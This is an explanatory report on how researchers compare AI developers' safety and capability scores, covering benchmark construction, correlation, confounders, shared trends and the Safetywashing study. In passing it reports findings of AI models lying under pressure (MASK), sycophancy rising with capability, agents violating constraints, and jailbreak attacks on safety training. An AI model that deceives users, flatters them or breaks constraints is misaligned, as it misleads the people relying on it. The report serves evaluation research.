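# Shared trends and the comparison of safety and capability across AI developers

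## What is compared when AI developers are compared

AI developers are the organisations that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Researchers compare their models on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure how well a model reasons, writes code or answers exam questions. Safety tests record what a model does when, say, a user asks for help with a fraud. With both results for a few dozen models, people ask whether the more capable models are also safer, and whether the more capable developers are too.

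Scores alone do not show whether capability and safety affect each other. Developers train with more computing power each year, use newer data and adopt one another's safety techniques, so capability and safety can rise together across the industry, and be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Researchers have methods for removing this shared trend and have begun to try them on AI models. To understand these methods, a reader needs to know what the scores are, which question they are meant to answer and what counts as one observation.

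### From test results to a table of developers

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts or situations with a rule for scoring what the model does. For example, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) gave each model 2,680 harmful requests, two in each of four languages for each of 335 risk categories drawn from government and company policies. A second model graded every reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and the average grade is the model's safety score. Higher is safer here, but many benchmarks publish a violation rate or an attack success rate, where lower is safer, so researchers have to reverse those scores before comparing results across benchmarks.

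A capability score compresses many benchmarks into one number per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The difficulty is that no two models have taken quite the same tests, and old tests become too easy. Epoch AI gets round this with a formula for the score that model m should reach on benchmark b:

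performance(m, b) = σ(α_b × [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Fitting the formula to all known results at once gives a C_m for every model, and models that do well on hard benchmarks get high values.

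The scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and its score can change when new data are added for other models. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may do so more aggressively. That bias would differ between developers, making comparisons between them less reliable.

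According to course material from Stanford AIMS Lab, every AI evaluation ends in a table with one row per system and one column per test item. A model's benchmark score is the average of its row. A larger table can then give each model one row, with its benchmark score, developer, release date and capability score. The five models below appear in both *AIR-BENCH Live* and a table of index scores from Epoch AI.

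| Model | Developer | Release | Capability score (ECI) | Safety score (AIR-BENCH Live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 127.46 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | October 2025 | 142.91 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 158.63 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 2026 | 158.27 | 1.00 |

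Naphade attributes the perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 entirely to moderation software that blocked every request before it reached the model. The scores therefore describe each service as a whole and don't show how either model would have replied. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a subtler mismatch, because *AIR-BENCH Live* treats it as a non-reasoning model, while Epoch AI's table lists it in its "thinking" mode.

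### Three questions for one scatter plot

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the usual chart in this field, with one dot per model. People use it to answer at least three different questions.

The measurement question is whether a safety benchmark merely measures capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for a large set of benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, is a clear case. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models' ranking by BBQ accuracy is closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Low capability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm gives a model tools and a harmful task, and scores how much of the task it completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*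 that a model that tries to complete the task and fails counts as safe.

The between-developer question is whether more capable developers have safer models. If they do, that would help customers and regulators decide whom to trust, whatever the reason. It would not show that capability made the models safer, because developers also differ in money, safety staff and how permissive they want their products to be. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests still differed in safety between developers.

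Comparisons can also test whether a single developer's safety changes as its capability rises. This question matters most to anyone deciding whether to worry about the next model, and the natural evidence is a model and its successor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine such pairs on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five successors and rose in four, with the largest clear rises in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). Comparing a model with its predecessor removes the differences between developers, but it does not isolate capability, because a successor usually differs in much else, including its safety training.

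### The vocabulary

A **correlation** is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two columns of a table move together. Pearson's version measures how near the points lie to a straight line. Over the five models above, the Pearson correlation between capability and safety is 0.66. Without the two models behind the filter, it is 0.02. Even five models are too few to draw conclusions from, but the drop shows how much two doubtful rows can change the correlation.

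The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. This suits capability indices, whose units are arbitrary, and keeps one extreme model from dominating the result. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across 72 models, so newer models tended to violate less.

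A **regression slope** is the steepness of the line that best fits the points, in the units of the data. Epoch AI estimates that the score of the best available model has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. Slope differs from correlation, which can be close to 1 even when the slope is tiny, if the points lie close to a nearly flat line. In the five-model table the slope is about 0.011, so a capability score ten points higher goes with a safety score about 0.11 higher.

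A **residual** is the actual score minus the score that the line predicts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the line predicts 0.81 and the model scored 0.52, so its residual is −0.29, meaning it is less safe than its capability would suggest. Researchers who "adjust for capability" usually work with residuals. For instance, Wang and colleagues correlated the residuals of two safety scores after adjusting each for capability.

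A **confounder** is something that influences two quantities and so creates an association between them. Release date is a proxy for several confounders, since later models have usually had both more computing power and newer safety training. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Model-language combinations with better general knowledge resisted attacks better, with a correlation of −0.47 between knowledge and attack success (lower attack success is safer). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so nearly all of the association came from stable differences between models or between languages.

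A **mediator** lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is better at spotting a harmful request in disguise. Capability is then a mediator between compute and safety. Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect under study, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes a distortion. Determining which of the two a variable is requires an argument about what causes what, not just the scores. The same variable may be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another.

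A **standard error** measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated on fresh samples. For a correlation among n unrelated models, when no true association exists, it is roughly 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for eighteen. In Wang and colleagues' study, two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across eighteen models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same developer, or from developers who copy each other, are not.

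### Developers and periods

Most of the methods for separating these questions start from a panel, meaning data on several developers, each observed in several periods. The notation is short. Developers carry the index i and periods the index t. C_it is the capability score of developer i in period t, and S_it is its safety score in the same period, turned so that higher is safer. The line of a regression then reads

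S_it = a + b × C_it + e_it

where a is the line's starting level, b is the slope and e_it is the residual. The between-developer question compares developers' averages over all periods, or their scores within a single period. The within-developer question follows one i and compares changes in C_it with changes in S_it. The measurement question needs no periods at all, though it does need several benchmarks.

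Two invented developers show how far the answers can diverge.

| Developer i | Period t | C_it | S_it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 130 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 140 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 140 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 | 0.70 |

The pooled correlation, over all four rows regardless of developer and period, is exactly zero. Yet each developer's safety rose by 0.10 as its capability rose by 10 points, and the more capable developer is less safe in both periods. A reader who saw only the scatter plot would report that capability and safety have nothing to do with each other. (Nor do the rises within each developer prove that capability helped. Both happened between the same two periods, so a shared trend would explain them equally well.)

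This problem appears in published work. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models use dangerous capabilities and compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The Pearson correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10, and the paper concluded that making models more capable does not inherently make them safer. That may well be right, and it fits the mixed record of the nine successor models. But the conclusion is about what happens when a model improves, while the 0.10 comes from different models by different developers. The correlation could be just as low if, as in the invented table, safety improved steadily within each developer but differences between developers hid the gain.

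### What counts as one observation

The smallest unit of comparison is the model configuration, which is a model with particular settings, such as how long it may reason before it answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks configurations, and its September index ties "GPT-6 Astra (max)" with "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)". Settings can change a model's score. For example, an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 136.22 with no extended reasoning and 139.22 with the longest allowance. Epoch AI's more recent table gives each model one score regardless of settings but still has a row for each setting, so Claude Opus 4.6 appears at least five times with the same score of 155.55. An analyst who did not remove the repeats would count one Anthropic model at least five times.

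The next level is the base model, the trained network that the different settings and offshoots share. One developer's base model may be used by another. The same table lists under DeepSeek a model that DeepSeek made by further training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Whether that row reflects DeepSeek's safety practice or Meta's depends on how much of the Llama model's behaviour survived the further training.

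C_it and S_it each describe one developer in one period, but a developer can release several models in a period, and the notation doesn't show how their scores are turned into one. Anthropic released two models in the last quarter of 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, with a capability score of 142.91, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 149.62. Anthropic's capability for that quarter could be the best score, the average, or the score of whichever model most people used. The 6.7-point gap between the two models equals nearly half a year of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. *AIR-BENCH Live* covers only the Haiku model, so pairing the best capability score with the available safety score would describe a model that Anthropic never released.

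The last unit of comparison is the developer itself, with one row for each organisation. This is the natural unit for asking which developer to trust, but it leaves very few rows. The main panel of Wang and colleagues has up to 22 models from only nine developers. OpenAI supplies six of the 22, while Anthropic, Google and Cohere supply one each, so a correlation across the models gives extra weight to whatever is peculiar to OpenAI. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families, and they resampled whole families when calculating uncertainty because models in the same family may resemble each other.

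## Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published the first large study of whether safety benchmarks merely measure capability. They were worried about "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model, the model does better on a test labelled "safety" because it knows more, and the developer presents the result as safety progress. They measured how closely models' scores on each benchmark follow the models' general capability, and found that around half of the benchmarks they examined follow it closely.

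### From twelve tests to one capability score

A base model has only learned to continue text. A chat model is a base model that its developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions and usually to refuse some harmful requests. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. All were open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024, made by eight developers, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. The main results exclude closed models, and therefore OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of the tests need probabilities that are hard to obtain from such models. The strongest models in the study are weak by today's standards. Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than any of them, scores about 31 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index.

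Each model was scored on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (commonsense inference). The scores form a matrix B, where B_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j.

The researchers then normalised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the average model on any test. Without this step, the test with the widest spread of scores would dominate the rest of the analysis.

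To get from twelve numbers per model to one, they used principal component analysis. This method looks for the set of weights w_1 to w_12, with squares summing to 1, that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. That set of weights is the first principal component, and the total is the capability score:

capability score of model i = w_1 × B_i1 + w_2 × B_i2 + … + w_12 × B_i12

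If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, the main dimension on which they differ is overall performance. This dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve tests among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

As a rough guide to scale, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5 if the twelve weights were equal, at about 0.29 each. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored highest among the chat models, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56. The real weights were probably close to equal, because each test correlates with the overall score at between 0.62 and 0.90 among the chat models. A plain average of the normalised scores would probably have ranked the models in much the same order.

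Zero on this scale is the average of the models in the study. Adding a model changes the means, the standard deviations and the weights, which changes every model's score. To place GPT-4o on the scale, the researchers had to drop two of the twelve tests and recalculate all the scores. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open-weight model.

In the last step, the researchers scored each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, then took the Spearman correlation across models between the capability score and the safety score. They repeated this with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. Where developers had not published the figure, the researchers estimated it as 6 × training tokens × parameters, which let them cover 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute is hardly an independent check, though, because it ranks the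 base models almost exactly as the capability score does, with a correlation of 0.97.

Ren and colleagues offered two comparisons for judging how high a correlation is. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and pairs of capability benchmarks in their own data correlated at 0.68 on average. They called anything below 0.40 low.

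### Results by area

The table gives the main results for the chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
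| Adversarial robustness | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial robustness | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Adversarial robustness | GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The two alignment benchmarks measure whether people, or a language model standing in for them, like a model's answers. People like competent answers, so the high correlations are unsurprising. The labels "safety" and "capability" are applied loosely. Ren and colleagues classified Chatbot Arena as a safety benchmark, whereas *PropensityBench* used the ranking from the same site, by then renamed LMArena, to measure capability.

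TruthfulQA asks 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as folk beliefs about health. A model can answer more of them correctly by knowing more, and its scores have a correlation of 0.81 with capability. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, also rise with capability. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, instead got worse as the chat models became more capable.

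Calibration is the most instructive case, because here the correlation has a mathematical explanation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Let c be the model's confidence and p the share of answers at that confidence that are actually correct. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and it splits into two parts:

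Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that depends on how often the model is right. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the second model has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.24 (lower is better), because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. For the square root of the calibration part alone, the correlation was 0.20. The results for image classifiers were almost the same.

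Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, correlates differently with capability on older and newer tests. ANLI is a set of reading questions that people wrote to fool the models of their day, and better models can now answer them. Newer tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and GCG, an automated method that finds a string of characters with the same effect. More capable chat models did slightly worse on these tests, with correlations of −0.28 and −0.31. With 26 models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.20, so these figures are weak evidence of any relationship. The published tables give no confidence intervals.

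In half of BBQ, the text is ambiguous and an unbiased model should say that it does not settle the question. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the test amounts to reading comprehension. The correlation with capability is −0.37 for the ambiguous half and 0.77 for the other. Desai and colleagues found BBQ accuracy to be closer to reasoning than to bias, but their accuracy figure averages both halves, so it mixes a test of bias with a test of reading.

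WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or mount an attack. A model gets a higher safety score by answering more of them incorrectly. This scoring nearly guarantees a negative correlation between safety and capability, measured at −0.88, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

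Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 "low", including strongly negative ones. That suits their purpose, because nobody can pass off a capability gain as safety progress on a test where the gain lowers the score. But "low" describes the relationship poorly, since sycophancy, at −0.67, is about as closely tied to capability as two capability benchmarks are to each other.

### Base models and chat models

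The researchers reported that their findings did not change markedly when they used base models instead of chat models. The results in their appendix support this for some benchmarks and contradict it for others.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| WMDP, all subjects | −0.91 | −0.89 |
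| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.32 | 0.29 |

Knowledge-like benchmarks have similar correlations with capability in both columns, but benchmarks of harmful requests do not. Base models have not been trained to refuse, and the safety score counts any response without harmful content as safe. Weak base models probably score better than strong ones because they cannot write coherent answers. Fine-tuning adds refusals, and how often a chat model refuses depends on what its developer wanted as well as on the model's capability, so the link with capability weakens.

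The correlations for the two bias benchmarks change sign between the two kinds of model, in opposite directions. None of the four values is far from zero given the standard error, so they are too weak to support a theory. Still, a researcher who tested only one kind of model would have reported the opposite sign from one who tested only the other.

### What later studies did with the method

The same research group soon applied part of the method to honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from being wrong. For each of 1,500 factual claims, the researchers put a model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement, and then asked it about the same claim neutrally to learn what it believed. A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and as inaccurate if the belief is false. Across 27 models,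 training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models with more training compute tended to lie more often.

This supports the view that a test's scores need not rise with capability if its design separates knowledge from behaviour. But the scoring may partly explain the negative correlation. The benchmark counts a model with no consistent belief about a claim as not lying, because the model cannot contradict itself. Small models know less, so some of their measured honesty may be ignorance, much as AgentHarm counts a model as safe when it fails at a harmful task. The 27 models also came from five families with different approaches to fine-tuning, and the correlation does not control for developer or date.

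Desai and colleagues (2026) compared 48 benchmarks pair by pair instead of using a single capability score. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmarks, but only by 0.04 on average. When they predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, a shared scoring method mattered far more than a shared subject. The important difference in scoring was whether a language model judged the answers.

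That finding suggests that test format could partly explain why some benchmarks in the 2024 results correlate with capability and others don't. All twelve tests behind the capability score have fixed correct answers, as do ETHICS and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while a judge model grades the jailbreak tests. Format can't explain all of the difference, because MT-Bench also relies on a judge and still correlates with capability at 0.79.

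Fewer researchers have used the principal component itself. Desai and colleagues proposed that future work subtract the first component from every benchmark and study what is left. Wang and colleagues tried a principal component analysis on 18 models, found the sample too small to support any underlying factor, and instead measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests.

### What the correlation records

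When the researchers presented their 2024 study online, a commenter raised an objection that applies to every study of this kind. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers had more safety research to draw on, so safety and capability scores could rise together just because both improve with release date. On this view, a correlation across models reflects what developers did over a few years and is weak evidence about the benchmark.

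The commenter's example was weapons knowledge. Unlearning is a kind of training that removes chosen knowledge. If developers started applying it to their strongest models, scores on WMDP would begin to rise with capability, even though the benchmark's questions had not changed.

Desai and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions they put to it. WMDP is meant to detect dangerous knowledge, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so one of the more capable models in their set appears ignorant and therefore safe. Across all 53 models, however, the more capable ones still score worse on benchmarks of unsafe behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability has changed direction. According to the 2025 paper by Ren and colleagues, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but still larger models later did better.

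The commenter added that anyone could shift the result by choosing which models to include. Adding more models with heavy safety training would make a benchmark look less dependent on capability. The 2024 study recommends that every new safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability, which gives benchmark designers a reason to choose models that produce a favorable result. The base and chat columns above show how much that choice could change the correlation. The choice can also change the result unintentionally, as when a correlation of −0.64 in Wang and colleagues' study disappeared after they added eleven models.

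One author replied and accepted much of this. He wrote that the correlations are not evidence of a causal or built-in connection between capability and a benchmark. They depend on the capability tests and models used, and the researchers do not claim that they will hold for more capable models or for models trained with new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models grow. He also thought the method makes most sense within one class of models, meaning those built with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one family.

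The reply concedes more than it seems to, because it does not claim that the correlations will hold for the next generation of models. The paper makes a causal claim that scores on many safety datasets can rise "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model". Somebody who moves research money away from a problem because larger models will solve it is also assuming that the correlation will continue. That assumption is safe for the Brier score, since the formula shows why accuracy improves the result. For TruthfulQA there is at least a plausible mechanism, because knowing the facts helps in answering questions about them. For the jailbreak and bias benchmarks there is only the correlation, which changes depending on which models are included.

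The paper does not control for release date or developer in any of its calculations. Ren and colleagues chose varied model families so that no single architecture would dominate, but this does not hold any variable fixed, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 still accounts for eight of the 26 chat models. The only groups they separated were base and chat models.

Even so, the objection about dates is weaker against this study than against most. The chat models all came out within about a year, and they differ in capability mainly because they differ in size. Alibaba released the eight Qwen1.5 models within a few months of each other, and their capability scores run from −7.56 to 2.46, which covers 10.0 of the 12.4 points between the best and worst chat models in the study. The gain over time was smaller. Meta's Llama 3 models, released about nine months after Llama 2, scored about three points higher at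 roughly equal size (1.10 against −1.86 for the small models, 4.58 against 1.21 for the large ones).

The base models offer a second check. TruthfulQA and ETHICS both correlate with capability at 0.70 among them, and safety fine-tuning cannot explain this because these models had none. Other differences between earlier and later base models, such as cleaner training data, could contribute, but the simplest explanation is that bigger models know more. In a chart of leading models from several years, safety training could explain such a correlation, because later models are both more capable and have had more safety training.

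Computing correlations within one family, as the author suggests, would remove most of the influence of developer and date. The paper contains no such calculation, and its data would hardly support one. Qwen1.5 is the only chat family with more than three models of the same generation, and with its eight models the standard error of a correlation is about 0.38.

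## How a shared trend produces a correlation

The commenter on the 2024 study suspected that safety and capability scores rise together only because both improve with release date. Two short equations can model this case, in which capability has no effect on safety but the two scores can still have a correlation of 0.9 or more.

### Two scores that follow one trend

With C_it and S_it again standing for the capability and safety scores of developer i in period t, suppose that

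C_it = a_i + g × F_t + u_it

S_it = b_i + d × F_t + v_it

F_t is the shared trend, and it has one value per period for the whole industry. A common shock is an event or force that moves many developers' scores in the same period, and a shared trend is a common shock that persists and accumulates, such as growth in training compute. The constants g and d are the amounts by which capability and safety rise when F_t rises by one unit. The terms a_i and b_i represent a developer's lasting characteristics, such as a large budget or a strict usage policy. The terms u_it and v_it cover everything else, including luck in a training run and noise in the tests. C_it does not appear in the second equation, so a developer that raised its capability and changed nothing else would not become safer.

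The correlation of two columns is their covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the covariance is the average product of the columns' deviations from their means. Subtracting the mean from the first equation gives

C_it − mean(C) = [a_i − mean(a)] + g × [F_t − mean(F)] + [u_it − mean(u)]

The second equation splits in the same way, into parts for b, F and v. Multiplying the two deviations produces nine products. Three of them pair matching parts: a with b, F with F, and u with v. The other six pair parts that have no obvious reason to move together, such as a developer's lasting advantage and the year. If every developer appears in every period, the products of a_i and F_t average exactly zero, because each a_i meets every value of F_t and the deviations of F_t add up to zero. Assume that luck is also unrelated to the year and to the developer's lasting traits, and the pooled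 covariance is

Cov(C, S) = g × d × Var(F) + Cov(a, b) + Cov(u, v)

The first term comes from the trend. It is positive whenever both scores rise with F, and it grows with the variance of F, which reflects how far the trend moved during the study. It is zero if all the models come from one period. Cov(a, b) captures the between-developer relationship, and is positive if developers with a lasting lead in capability also have a lasting lead in safety. It could be positive because rich developers can afford both, or negative because permissive developers attract the users who pay for capability. Cov(u, v) is positive if a developer that does unusually well on capability, for itself and for its year, also does unusually well on safety. Here that can happen only if something else affects both scores, such as a hurried release that lowers them.

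The pooled slope is this covariance divided by the variance of capability, which splits in the same way:

slope = [g × d × Var(F) + Cov(a, b) + Cov(u, v)] / [g² × Var(F) + Var(a) + Var(u)]

When the trend is much larger than the differences between developers, the slope is close to d/g, the safety gained per year divided by the capability gained per year. In this world, it would be wrong to interpret the slope as the amount of safety that one more point of capability brings.

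If capability does affect safety, the second equation gains a term β × C_it. The covariance then gains β × Var(C), so the pooled slope becomes β plus the expression above. An analyst with only the pooled slope cannot separate the two parts. A slope of 0.5 could come entirely from capability, entirely from the trend, or from any mixture of them, including a harmful effect of capability outweighed by a strong trend.

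This result depends on every developer appearing in every period, but real tables have gaps. In Epoch AI's list of index scores, Meta has no model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026, and Thinking Machines first appears in July 2026. With such gaps, two more terms remain, g × Cov(F, b) and d × Cov(a, F). If the developers that join late are also more permissive, the first term is negative, and the pooled correlation falls for a reason unrelated to any developer's progress.

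### Nine invented observations

A small example puts numbers on the formula. The three developers and all their scores are invented.

| Developer | Capability, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Safety, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 53 | 61 | 72 | 40 | 47 | 51 |
| Y | 49 | 60 | 71 | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Z | 48 | 59 | 67 | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

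Across all nine pairs of scores, the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.89, the Spearman correlation is 0.87, and the pooled slope is 0.47. Among nine unrelated observations, a Pearson correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries, so the result is statistically significant by the usual standards. A reader might naturally conclude that ten more points of capability bring almost five more points of safety.

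The averages in the last row show that the correlation comes from the shared trend. Capability rises by 10 a year and safety by 5, so g is 10 and d is 5 if F counts the years as −1, 0 and 1. The variance of F is then 2/3, and the trend term is 10 × 5 × 2/3, or 33.3. The developers' three-year averages are 62, 60 and 58 for capability and 46, 43 and 46 for safety. The second term, Cov(a, b), is zero because the most and least capable developers are equally safe. The full covariance is 32.7, so the third term must be −0.7. The trend therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole covariance, and removing it leaves a small negative covariance.

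Dividing 32.7 by 70, the variance of capability, gives the slope of 0.47, which is close to d/g = 0.5. The averages in the last row would be the same if each point of capability added half a point of safety and the trend had no separate effect on safety. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at how developers differ within a year.

The pooled correlation also rises with the number of years studied. If the yearly gains and the differences between developers stay the same, the correlation is 0.74 with two years of data, 0.89 with three, and 0.97 with six, because the variance of F grows from 0.25 with two years to 2.9 with six. Two research groups could therefore study the same developers with the same tests and disagree about how closely safety follows capability, only because one group included older models.

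### What the trend is made of

F_t can stand for different forces, and whether removing it is a correction or a mistake depends on which ones. People usually name training compute, newer data, published safety techniques, common benchmarks and regulation.

Compute is the hard case because two causal explanations produce the same rising F_t and the same nine numbers. In the first, capability is a mediator that carries an effect of compute through to safety, so an analyst who subtracts the trend removes part of that effect. In the second, growing revenue pays for larger training runs and, separately, for larger safety teams. Revenue is then a confounder, and a developer that bought more compute without hiring anyone for safety would see no gain in safety.

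Newer data looks more like a confounder. Text collected later contains more recent facts, more discussion of how earlier chatbots failed, and more published test questions, so it can raise both safety and capability scores in a model of unchanged size. There is some evidence that published test questions raise capability scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economic study of what AI models cost for their quality, fitted one capability number to each of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The scale relies on ten older benchmarks to connect earlier models with later ones. Zhu could test whether nine of these work the same way for equally capable models released in different years, and six did not. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, although, as Zhu notes, models from different years also differ in other ways.

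Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The models kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But the spacing between them changed a good deal, and the estimated price of one unit of capability fell by about half in the version of the analysis that takes the scores at face value. In a comparison of safety and capability, such a change would barely affect a Spearman correlation but could change a regression slope a lot, because the slope depends on the distances between models.

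Published safety techniques and regulation can raise safety scores across the industry without making any model more capable. When one developer publishes a way of training models to refuse, others can copy it, and a legal duty to test models before release would have a similar effect. These changes need not be confounders in the strict sense, but they can still contribute to the correlation because they arrive while capability is rising for other reasons. If safety follows its own trend, H_t, instead of F_t, the first term of the pooled covariance becomes g × d × Cov(F, H), and Cov(F, H) is positive when both trends rise over the same years, whatever their causes. Some safety techniques do depend on scale. A developer that uses a strong model to grade another model's answers during safety training gets better grading from a stronger one, so scale improves safety in this way.

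Common benchmarks affect scores more directly than they affect the models. A developer that prepares for the well-known capability tests probably prepares for the well-known safety tests too, which raises both scores without much change in what the model does for ordinary users. Test preparation is a confounder for all three questions at the start of this report, because none of them is about whether one kind of preparation goes with another.

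"Controlling for the trend" can mean different things depending on the question. Someone who asks whether scale makes models safer wants to keep the part of the trend that comes from compute and capability, and remove the part that comes from copied techniques, regulation and test preparation. Controlling for release date can't separate the two parts, because release date reflects all of these factors.

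### Correlation without a common cause

Statisticians have long known that two series with separate trends can correlate strongly even when they have no common cause, not even an indirect one.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave an example from the years 1866 to 1911, when the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell. Their correlation over those 46 years was 0.95. By the ordinary formula, this is more than six standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against chance. Yule imagined an enthusiast who would credit both declines to the progress of science, but he thought most people would agree that the correlation is nonsense. He was also dissatisfied with the usual explanation that both quantities depend on time, writing, "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor."

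He explained that the formula assumes independent observations, whereas each year's death rate is close to the previous year's. To show how much this matters, he took two smooth waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to either +1 or −1, depending on whether the two lines slope the same way. Among short stretches chosen at random, the values furthest from the true one are the most common. Even when he set the true correlation to 0.5, stretches one-fifth of a cycle long gave a value above 0.9 nearly half the time and below −0.8 about one time in eight.

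Smooth waves are a special case, so Yule also used random numbers. He made a series in which each value was the previous one plus a random number, which statisticians now call a random walk. Short samples from it tend to tilt up or down. In 60 samples of ten values, when the first value was one unit above the sample's average, the last tended to be about 0.6 below it. Random numbers that had not been summed showed no such tilt. Two tilted samples correlate, positively or negatively, even if nothing connects them.

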